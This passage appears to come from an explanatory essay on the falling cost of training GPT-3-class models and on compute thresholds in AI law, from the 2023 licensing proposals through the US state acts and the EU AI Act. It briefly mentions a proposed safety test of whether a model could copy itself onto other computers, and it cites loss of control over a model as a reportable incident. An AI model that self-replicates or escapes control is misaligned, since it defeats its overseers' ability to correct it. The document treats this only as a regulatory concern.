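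The company had a stronger case that it had reduced the labour of keeping a run going. Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B*, from May 2023, describes a 6.7-billion-parameter model that the company trained on a trillion tokens in nine and a half days, using 440 A100s at a cost of about $200,000. Hardware failed four times, and each time the software detected the fault, isolated the machine and resumed training without human help. A year earlier, Meta's engineers had restarted OPT-175B's training by hand at least 35 times, though that run was larger and longer, so the comparison is not exact.

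### Why equal predicted loss is not equal ability

The corrected formula predicts that LLaMA-13B would be worse than GPT-3, but it did better on most tests. One explanation is that the formula describes models trained on DeepMind's text with DeepMind's methods. The figure of 2.009 for GPT-3 estimates how a model with its parameter and token counts would have done under those conditions. The formula doesn't account for the different text that OpenAI and Meta each used, or for Meta's several improvements to the model's internal design. It is also based on models with at most 16 billion parameters, so applying it to GPT-3's 175 billion is a long extrapolation.

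Even a measured loss is an average over many tokens, so two models can have the same loss while one predicts code better and the other predicts news articles better. For example, MPT-30B was slightly weaker on language tests than Meta's LLaMA model of about the same size but much stronger at programming, which MosaicML attributed to the large share of code in MPT-30B's training text. Black and colleagues gave a similar warning about their comparisons with GPT-3, in which they considered training data the biggest unknown.

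Some test scores also do not follow the loss. Touvron and colleagues found that their LLaMA models' scores on most tests rose steadily during training as the loss fell, but there were two exceptions. On WinoGrande, the models with 33 billion and 65 billion parameters performed about equally throughout training. Scores on SIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, varied so much that the researchers doubted the test's reliability.

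The evidence that smaller models equal GPT-3 is weakest for factual knowledge. Touvron and colleagues give no GPT-3 score for TriviaQA, the general-knowledge test. LLaMA-13B got 64.0% with 64 examples in the prompt, while OpenAI had reported 71.2% for GPT-3. The two teams may not have used the same selection of questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A lower score for the smaller model is consistent with Brown and colleagues' finding that TriviaQA scores rise with model size. The only LLaMA model to pass 71.2% was the 65-billion-parameter one, which took 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, more than GPT-3.

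## 2023: calls for licensing, and the objection that falling costs would defeat it

Meta announced LLaMA-13B three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and a few weeks before it released GPT-4, a much more capable successor to GPT-3. In the spring and summer of 2023, several executives and researchers proposed requiring developers to get a government licence for the most capable models. Critics replied that such a rule could not last, because the cost of training a model with any given ability kept falling.

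### Altman's proposal in the Senate

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a US Senate subcommittee that the government might require licences and tests for developing and releasing models "above a threshold of capabilities" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific rules, Altman proposed a new agency that could grant and revoke licences, a set of safety tests, and audits by independent experts. One test would check whether a model could copy itself onto other computers.

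Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. He did not want licences for the models of the time, so GPT-3 and similar models would have been exempt.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law should define the models it covered. Altman answered that the easiest way was to set a threshold for training compute. The threshold would have to change over time, and might go down as researchers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a threshold based on capability, though it would be harder to write. It would cover, for example, models that could manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour, or help create new biological agents. Startups, individual researchers and open-source developers below the threshold would have faced lighter rules.

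The other two witnesses proposed regulating later stages, without requiring anyone to get permission to train a model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wanted a safety review, modelled on US drug approval, before a company offered a product to about 100 million people. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses.

### *Frontier AI Regulation*

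*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., July 2023) described a licensing scheme in more detail. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety.

Under their scheme, a developer would need a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop one. The deployment licence would resemble the approval a company needs before selling a drug. Anderljung and colleagues gave two main reasons for licensing development. Thieves could steal a model before its release, and a company could do harm with a model it used only internally. To get a development licence, a company might have to protect its models against theft and assess the risks before starting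 a new training run. American law already has similar rules for experimental aircraft and laboratories that keep certain dangerous germs and toxins.

Anderljung and colleagues also proposed registration and reporting. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest work and might be too burdensome for the models of 2023.

They did not settle on a legal definition, but suggested that a regulator could start with models trained on a very large amount of compute. A footnote gave 10²⁶ FLOP as a figure that perhaps no model had yet reached. That is about 320 times GPT-3's training compute, and would have cost roughly $450 million on A100 chips at 40% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour.

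In testimony that Anderljung and colleagues quote, Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, had called for a licensing regime that would also let the government stop developers from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability. He also wanted guarantees of security before anyone deployed such a model.

A private person with a modest budget would have needed no licence under Altman's scheme or a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, because they could not have trained a model that came close to requiring one. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their plan partly depended on individuals lacking the resources. If the necessary resources became available to "millions of actors rather than a handful", they wrote, governments might have to put more effort into regulating how people used the models and protecting against dangerous uses.

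### The case that licensing would fail

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, had already argued that costs would fall that far. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), they considered the idea that only licensed organisations should be able to build state-of-the-art models.

They began with enforcement. A malicious developer can ignore a licensing law and train a model anyway, so the government needs a way to find unlicensed training. One suggestion was to have data centre operators report any customer who used more than a certain amount of computing, so that officials could investigate.

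That approach depends on dangerous models needing a lot of computing. As hardware and algorithms improve, the authorities have to watch more customers, including smaller ones. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that enforcement would take "increasingly draconian surveillance measures" and more international cooperation than governments had ever achieved. Keeping the methods secret was no longer possible, because several organisations had published their complete code and training procedures.

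They accepted that requiring a licence only for models above a compute threshold, as OpenAI and others had proposed, might be more feasible. But they thought enforcement would still require extraordinary government powers unless every capable developer chose to comply. They expected the rule to provide a few years' delay at most. After that, too many people would be able to afford training for any government to police them all.

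Narayanan and Kapoor offered two pieces of evidence on cost. The first was that training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. This number seems to come from a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured compute, not price. Pilz and colleagues cite that study for a 97.7% fall in the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 classifier, which is a factor of about 44. If that is the source, the price fell even further, because each operation also became cheaper.

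Their other example was Falcon, then one of the best language models that anyone could download. Its developers trained it on 384 A100s for 60 days, or about 553,000 GPU-hours, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimated the cost at under $1 million. They put Amazon's price for one A100 at $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, which would bring the total to between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. Their estimate holds only near the bottom of that range, since the run would have cost $1.1 million at $2 an hour, but they noted that bulk buyers usually pay less.

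Falcon is good evidence that a medium-sized company could by then afford GPT-3's level of compute, as MosaicML's estimate had suggested the year before. At 40% utilization, 553,000 A100-hours gives about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a little less than GPT-3 took. But the licensing proposals targeted much larger models. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken 400 times as much compute as Falcon, so Falcon's price is weak evidence of how soon a small developer could afford a run that size.

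Narayanan and Kapoor's other main objection was that licensing would do harm even if it worked, because it would leave a handful of companies in control of the best models. If thousands of apps ran on one company's model, a single security flaw would affect them all. If every employer screened applicants with the same model, someone it rejected once might be rejected everywhere. These companies would also gain influence over what people could say to chatbots and what opinions they heard in reply, and more power to shape regulation in their favour. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted many companies, universities and non-profit groups to build and test advanced models.

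Anderljung and colleagues also listed concentration of power among the possible drawbacks of licensing. How serious it is depends on where the compute threshold is set. At 10²⁶ FLOP, a licence would have added paperwork to a project that already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the price of computing kept out far more competitors than the paperwork would have. At 10²³ FLOP, licensing would have applied to Falcon, and to volunteer groups once they could train a model somewhat larger than GPT-NeoX-20B.

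### Can a rule be unenforceable and still stifle competition?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI #16: AI in the UK* (2023). He wrote that people often said both that licensing was unenforceable and that it would stifle competition, and that it was very hard for both to be true. A rule that nobody can enforce should not keep competitors out of the market. He allowed an exception for a rule that hinders other developers, but not enough to achieve its purpose. He also objected that the arguments about concentration and security flaws did not address the reasons people feared human extinction from AI.

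The exception is more likely than Mowshowitz's brief mention of it suggests. A startup with investors and a product to sell will probably apply for a licence or give up the project, but an anonymous group that intends to break the law anyway may do neither. Licensing could then reduce honest competition without stopping the developers who worry the government most.

A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter made a similar point by comparing AI models with opiates. Legal barriers in the United States had reduced the number of people who got opiates legally, and probably total consumption, but had also driven many people to illegal sellers. By this reasoning, an imperfectly enforced rule can still reduce an activity. Halving the number of AI models is worthwhile if each extra model adds a little harm, but if one model could cause a catastrophe, halving the number only makes the catastrophe less likely.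 The reader doubted that governments could control computing any better than opiates if better algorithms cut the compute needed for a powerful model by orders of magnitude.

The two claims can also be true at different times. While a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, only a few companies can build one and the government can easily find them, so a licensing rule is enforceable and can also stifle competition. Once a model with the same abilities costs a few thousand dollars, the government can no longer find everyone who might build one. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that licensing might gain a few years, so much of their disagreement with Mowshowitz is about how valuable those years are. Someone who fears extinction and thinks researchers could use the time to make AI safer would value them much more than someone who mainly worries about a few companies controlling the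 technology.

Another reader warned that the delay could end abruptly. The human brain seems to learn far more efficiently than AI models do, so the reader thought much more efficient algorithms must be possible, but nobody could know when researchers would find them. A government that relied on compute controls might get no warning before they stopped working.

Mowshowitz's reply is a fair criticism of anyone who makes the two claims without saying to whom or when each applies. It does not address Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about falling costs.

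### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues, whose paper first appeared online in November 2023, took up the question of who benefits when training gets cheaper. They describe training as two conversions:

**compute = f_h(dollars)**

**performance = f_a(compute)**

Cheaper hardware raises f_h, and better algorithms raise f_a. Together, these functions determine how good a model a developer can train on a given budget.

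When either function improves, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which everyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model. The access effect helps small developers match what the leaders could do in the past, while the performance effect moves the leaders further ahead.

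An invented example shows how the effects combine. Suppose a company spends $100 million on each training run and an individual spends $10,000. In year 0, a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP. The price of compute then halves every two years, and the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every year because of better algorithms. To compare models from different years, the table shows how much compute each run would have needed in year 0 to reach the same performance.

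| Year | Person's actual compute (FLOP) | Person's year-0 equivalent | Company's actual compute (FLOP) | Company's year-0 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²² | 1 × 10²² | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 2 × 10²² | 8 × 10²² | 2 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁶ |
| 4 | 4 × 10²² | 6.4 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 6.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 6 | 8 × 10²² | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁶ | 5.1 × 10²⁸ |
| 8 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 4.1 × 10²⁹ |
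| 10 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 × 10²⁷ | 3.3 × 10³⁰ |

The person matches the company's year-0 model shortly before year 9. By then the company has a model that would have taken 10,000 times as much compute in year 0, so the ratio between them has not changed. Whatever level of performance a dangerous ability requires, the company will reach it about nine years before the person does. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will generally discover new dangers first. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare, for example by fixing security flaws before criminals have models that can find them.

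The length of the interval depends on assumptions that may not hold. Leading companies have lengthened it by raising their spending much faster than everyone else and by keeping some of their best methods secret. OpenAI, for example, described GPT-2's design in detail in 2019 but published almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. The interval is shorter for tasks where further improvement is of little use, because small developers can catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a company gains little from spending more on them.

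Releasing a model's parameters, as BigScience did with BLOOM, can eliminate the interval. Meta shared LLaMA only with researchers who applied for it, but Anderljung and colleagues report that users had posted the parameters on several websites within a week. A rule that applies only to training would not affect people who download a model and use it without training it further.

Small specialised models are another exception to the pattern. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly 1/3,000 of the compute used for GPT-3. They suggest that similar biological tools could help someone make a weapon. A compute threshold designed for language models would miss such tools.

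### A fixed capability and a fixed amount of compute

The two functions also show why falling costs affect a capability rule differently from a compute rule. Suppose one law requires a licence for any model at least as capable as the company's year-0 model, and another for any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. In year 0, both laws cover the same models.

Cheaper hardware and better algorithms both make the capability law's threshold easier to cross. The person with $10,000 can cross it shortly before year 9, and the government then has to watch everyone with a similar budget. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies fully to this kind of law.

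The compute law counts operations, so its threshold becomes easier to cross only as hardware gets cheaper. If the price of compute halves every two years, the person cannot afford a run of that size for about 27 years. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a compute threshold would gain only a few years, because hardware and algorithms would both keep lowering the cost of "any given capability threshold". That is true, but they did not separate this cost from the cost of reaching a compute threshold, which better algorithms do not lower.

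They were still right that a compute threshold would lose much of its effect. When the person matches the company's year-0 model, the training run takes about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is less than GPT-3 took and nearly 500 times below the legal limit. The law then no longer covers a model that legislators once considered dangerous enough to license, though it has not become harder to enforce.

A regulator could prevent this by lowering the threshold as algorithms improve, which Altman had told Ossoff might be necessary. In the example, the limit would have to halve every year. Just before year 9 it would be about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the amount $10,000 would buy by then. The compute law would then amount to the capability law, with the same enforcement problem. The regulator would also have to measure how fast algorithms were improving, although the leading companies keep many of their improvements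 secret.

Some contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation* preferred a definition that covered models beyond the existing frontier, for instance those trained with more compute than any model already in use. That threshold would rise as the leading companies spent more, and an individual would probably never reach it. It would also release each generation of models from regulation once a larger one was in use.

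Pilz and colleagues argue that monitoring the largest computing clusters is still worthwhile, because the largest training runs are likely to produce the most dangerous new abilities. They warn that monitoring may not be enough if individuals become able to train a model capable of great harm. Governments could then restrict the other things an attacker needs, for example by requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders. Pilz and colleagues suggest that, for the most dangerous abilities, governments may have to stop certain kinds of research before the knowledge spreads.

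## 2023 to 2026: the thresholds that became law

Between October 2023 and July 2026, the US president, three American states and the European Union adopted rules with compute thresholds, which apply once the training of a model passes a stated number of operations. The rules require developers to file reports, publish documents or notify the authorities, but not to get a licence or any other permission before training.

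The table compares each threshold with the 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. It also includes SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed.

| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Line as a multiple of GPT-3's compute | Money test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | 318 | None | Ended January 2025 |
| The same order, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ | 0.32 | None | Ended January 2025 |
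| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ | 318 | Computing cost above $100 million | Never became law |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 318 | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | 318 | The same | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | 318 | The same | Takes effect January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 32 | None | In force since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
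| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | 10²³ (a guideline) | 0.32 | None | The same |

A language model trained with GPT-3's compute crosses only the EU's lower line.

### The executive order and SB 1047

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the order as the first real example of a compute threshold. The order's main threshold was 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, the figure that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested in a footnote in July 2023.

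The order applied to companies. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a company building or planning a model above the threshold had to notify the government, report how it protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things.

The order also set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. That is still about a thousand times the compute used for AlphaFold, so the order would not have covered models trained with similar compute.

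President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By then California's legislature had passed a bill with the same threshold, SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener had introduced in February 2024. The final version applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also applied to developers who fine-tuned such a model, meaning trained it further, with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. Developers' main duty, described in an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, was to set up a programme for governing the model's risks before training began. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

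SB 1047's cost test would have mattered more as computing got cheaper. At 2023 prices, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $450 million, so any run that met the compute test also met the $100 million cost test. Once computing became more than four and a half times cheaper, the same run would have cost less than $100 million and fallen outside the law. From then on, the law would have covered only runs that cost more than $100 million, which no one with a modest budget could afford. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that falling costs would force a government to police more and more people. A cost test avoids that by letting older levels of capability go unregulated as they get cheaper.

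### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, based mainly on disclosure, and it became law on 29 September 2025.

New York and Illinois then adopted nearly the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026.

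In all three states, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, and a frontier developer is a person who trains one. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer has a few light duties. When it releases a model, it must publish a short report that lists the languages the model handles, its intended uses, any restrictions on those uses, and a way to contact the developer. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over the model that injures someone, to the state within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

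Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

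New York and Illinois come closest to the registration schemes that researchers proposed in 2023. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The statement names the company, its main owners and its contacts. Neither state requires an official to review the model before the company proceeds.

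### Why the revenue test leaves individuals out

An individual can be a frontier developer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a "person" to include an individual, and so does the Illinois act. The Californian law, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses "person" without defining it. Someone who trained a model at home with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have to file the short report and the incident reports, at least in New York and Illinois.

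In each state the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, but only from a large developer. An individual who ignored the lighter duties would break the law without risking that fine.

The main duties apply to almost no individuals, however capable their models, because hardly any private person has $500 million in annual revenue. Even if a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost $1,000, a student who used one to train a frontier model would not be a large frontier developer. Lowering the compute threshold to 10²³ FLOP would not extend these duties to individuals unless the legislature also changed the revenue test.

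The same test exempts a company with few sales, even if it has raised $1 billion from investors. New York's original act could have covered such a company. According to a summary on JD Supra, it defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing to train such models. It also covered distilled models, which are small models trained on a larger one's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Hochul objected that the bill placed broad obligations on large models without being specific enough. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

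California's legislators deliberately exempted small developers. In SB 53's opening findings, they wrote that they wanted to follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also wrote that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might pose a significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state might then need another law.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the review is unlikely to extend the law to individuals. The department must recommend changes that keep "frontier model" at the frontier of AI development and "large frontier developer" limited to well-resourced companies. As the leading companies use more compute, the department is more likely to recommend raising the compute threshold than lowering it.

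### The European Union's two lines

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, contains one compute threshold in its own text. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk, meaning a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market. The provider, roughly the developer who puts the model on the market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Because developers plan their computing in advance, the notice may be due before training finishes. The provider must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

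A provider can argue to the Commission that a model above the threshold is not among the most advanced. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The act places lighter duties on providers of every general-purpose model, but its definition of such a model includes no numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) added one. A model normally counts if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text. The Commission chose this figure as typical for a billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of data.

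Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the consultation draft proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP. The Commission explains in a footnote that several of the models it first looked at used less than 10²³ FLOP. Universities and non-profit groups had trained those models purely for research, so the Commission decided they did not represent the models the act was meant to cover.

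That tenfold change matters for models of GPT-3's ability. GPT-NeoX-20B took 5.7 × 10²² FLOP and LLaMA-13B took 7.8 × 10²², so both are above the draft threshold but below the final one. GPT-3 and its full-size copies took at least three times the final threshold, but by 2023 a developer could match most of GPT-3's test scores while staying below it.

The Commission's examples also show that the threshold tracks model size only loosely. A 600-million-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens exceeds it, at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, while a 3.8-billion-parameter model trained on 3.3 trillion tokens falls below it, at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

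The 10²³ figure is less rigid than the American thresholds. A model above it does not count if it can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, and a model below it can "exceptionally" count if it is capable of a wide range of tasks. The Commission could use that exception against a cheap model that matched GPT-3, although the guidelines give no example of a model qualifying this way. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

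### What an individual would owe in the EU

The AI Act's definition of a provider includes natural persons, and the act has no revenue test. An individual who trains a language model with more than 10²³ FLOP can therefore have legal duties in the EU, depending on what happens to the model afterwards.

The duties begin when the developer places the model on the EU market, which means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. Internal use also counts if the model is essential to a service for other people. Someone who trains a model out of curiosity and keeps it to themselves has none of these duties.

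| What the person does with the model | What they owe |
|---|---|
| Keeps it for private use or research | Nothing |
| Gives it away outside any commercial activity | Nothing |
| Releases it as open source as part of a business | A copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| Sells access to it, or releases it under a restrictive licence as part of a business | The same two duties, technical documents for the authorities and for other developers, and a representative in the EU if the person is based elsewhere |

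The boundary between the second and third rows is unclear. The European Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market, but does not say when an individual's free upload is commercial. It refers readers to the EU's general guide to product rules and says each case needs its own assessment. Its reason for raising the threshold from 10²² suggests it has little interest in hobbyists.

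To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and must publish its parameters, its design and instructions for use. A research-only licence does not qualify, so a developer who released a model under the terms Meta used for OPT-175B would not get the exemption. Nor would a developer who charged for access or hosted the model only on a website that shows paid advertisements. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

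Open-source developers still have two duties, both concerning training data. They must have a copyright policy that includes a way to identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs from the use of their work, and they must publish a summary of the material in the training set. Neither should be very hard for someone who trained on a well-documented public dataset, though collecting pages from the web would mean more work.

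Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for an individual with little or no turnover is €15 million. The Commission has promised to enforce the rules proportionately, and a fine near that size for a missing data summary seems very unlikely. Still, the EU can fine an individual over a model of GPT-3's scale, while the three American states reserve their main penalties for companies with over $500 million in revenue.

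None of this amounts to licensing or registration. A provider does not have to tell the Commission about a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it keeps the technical documents for the authorities until an official asks for them.

### People who modify an existing model

Most people with a small budget start from an open-weight model and train it further. In the EU, someone who does this normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

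The one-third threshold is high for a capable model. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a person could use up to 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify it, more than three times GPT-3's training compute, before becoming a provider. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is instead a third of the relevant EU threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

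The Commission sets the threshold as a fraction because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data, unless the original model posed systemic risk. In that case the modifier takes on all the duties for systemic-risk models, including notifying the Commission. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning will stay below the threshold.

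Heim and Koessler's figures support that expectation but also show a weakness in the rule. They report that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the compute of the main training run, and that it took about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. But they also report that fine-tuning and other changes made after the main run can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more compute would. A person can therefore make a downloaded model much more capable while using far less than a third of its original compute.

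The American laws add the compute for later training to that of the original run. Even so, someone who slightly fine-tunes a model already above 10²⁶ FLOP probably does not become a frontier developer in California or New York, because the definition there refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". The Illinois definition omits those words, so it is less clear whether it includes fine-tuners. If it did, an individual would still have only the lighter duties.

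### Which operations count

The European Commission tells providers to count every operation equally, including those on low-precision numbers such as the 8-bit numbers DeepSeek used. The three American laws also state their thresholds as a total number of operations, with no discount for low precision. Chips process low-precision numbers faster, so using them makes each threshold cheaper to reach.

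The American laws cover "integer or floating-point operations", while the AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. A developer who trained entirely with integers might argue that the EU's thresholds did not apply. This is mostly theoretical for now, since nearly all training uses floating-point numbers.

For the EU's lower threshold, developers count only the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. For the 10²⁵ threshold, they must also count the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even data they later discarded. They can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any larger model they distilled into the new one. Someone who trains a small model on the output of a much larger one therefore does not have to count the larger model's training compute, which makes it easier to produce a capable model below the threshold.

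An estimate of training compute needs to be accurate only to within 30%. Providers can track their chips' use or multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. Anyone who knows those two numbers can therefore check in a minute where a planned model falls relative to the thresholds.

### Why lawmakers chose high lines

Heim and Koessler give several reasons for regulating by training compute. It tends to rise with a model's abilities and so, roughly, with the harm the model could do. A developer can calculate it cheaply and estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute to stay below it usually gets a weaker model.

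Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold exempts anyone without a large budget. Pistillo and colleagues consider this an advantage because it lets regulators focus on potentially dangerous systems without burdening small companies, universities and individual researchers. The two papers are not independent, since Lennart Heim co-wrote both.

Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100 chip running at its full advertised speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, the chip would take about ten years to reach the EU's lower threshold, a thousand to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and ten thousand to reach the American threshold.

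A high threshold needs regular review because the leading developers move past it. Heim and Koessler found that the compute used to train the largest models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, the leaders go from the EU's upper threshold to the American one in about 20 months. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP when Illinois passed its law, and that analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold that covers only the most advanced models today will therefore cover many ordinary commercial ones within a few years, although nearly all of them will still come from companies.

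### Hooker's criticism

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that training compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler agree that some models trained with a lot of compute are harmless and that some trained with little are dangerous. But they reply that the criticism overlooks the purpose of a threshold, which they think should serve only as a first filter for choosing which models regulators examine. They want tests of a model's capabilities to then determine which safety measures its developer must take. They also expect the link between compute and capability to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

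GPT-3's successors support Hooker's argument that compute thresholds become obsolete. A legal threshold set in 2020 at GPT-3's training compute would have missed LLaMA-13B less than three years later, although that model beat GPT-3 on most tests.

The reply works well for harmless models above a threshold, because a company can show that such a model is safe, and the AI Act lets a provider contest the presumption of systemic risk. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter misses them and they never reach the second stage. In the EU, the Commission can designate such a model, but this is only a partial remedy, because the Commission has to know about the model first and small developers do not have to notify it. The three American laws define a frontier model by compute alone, with no exception for a dangerous model trained with less.

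Updating the threshold is difficult because there are reasons to move it in either direction. Heim and Koessler, like Altman, see better algorithms as a reason to lower it. They also say that better algorithms and cheaper hardware can be a reason to raise it, because the threshold then covers more developers with few resources, and supervising them all becomes a burden for everyone. Both reasons grow stronger as training gets cheaper. While a dangerous ability costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, a single threshold can cover it and still exempt individuals. Once an individual can afford it, the regulator has to choose between covering that ability and exempting individuals.

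The AI Act partly avoids that choice because its definition of systemic risk changes as the most advanced models improve. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the European Commission says this level is not fixed. Over time, a provider whose model only matches an older one therefore has a stronger case for release from the systemic-risk duties.

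## 2024 to 2026: what individuals and small labs have trained

Between 2024 and 2026, several individuals and university groups trained language models from scratch, by their own accounts for less than $10,000, and published their code. The earliest copied GPT-2, which OpenAI had introduced 15 months before GPT-3. By 2026, a small team's model had come close to GPT-3 on some tests but was still far behind on others.

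### GPT-2 for under $50

The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters. Training it cost about $43,000 in 2019, according to *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (Karpathy, 2026), a post by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. He based this on 32 of Google's TPU v3 AI chips running for 168 hours at $8 per chip per hour, the price at the time. His sources for the details are a Reddit thread and a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which makes the figure less certain.

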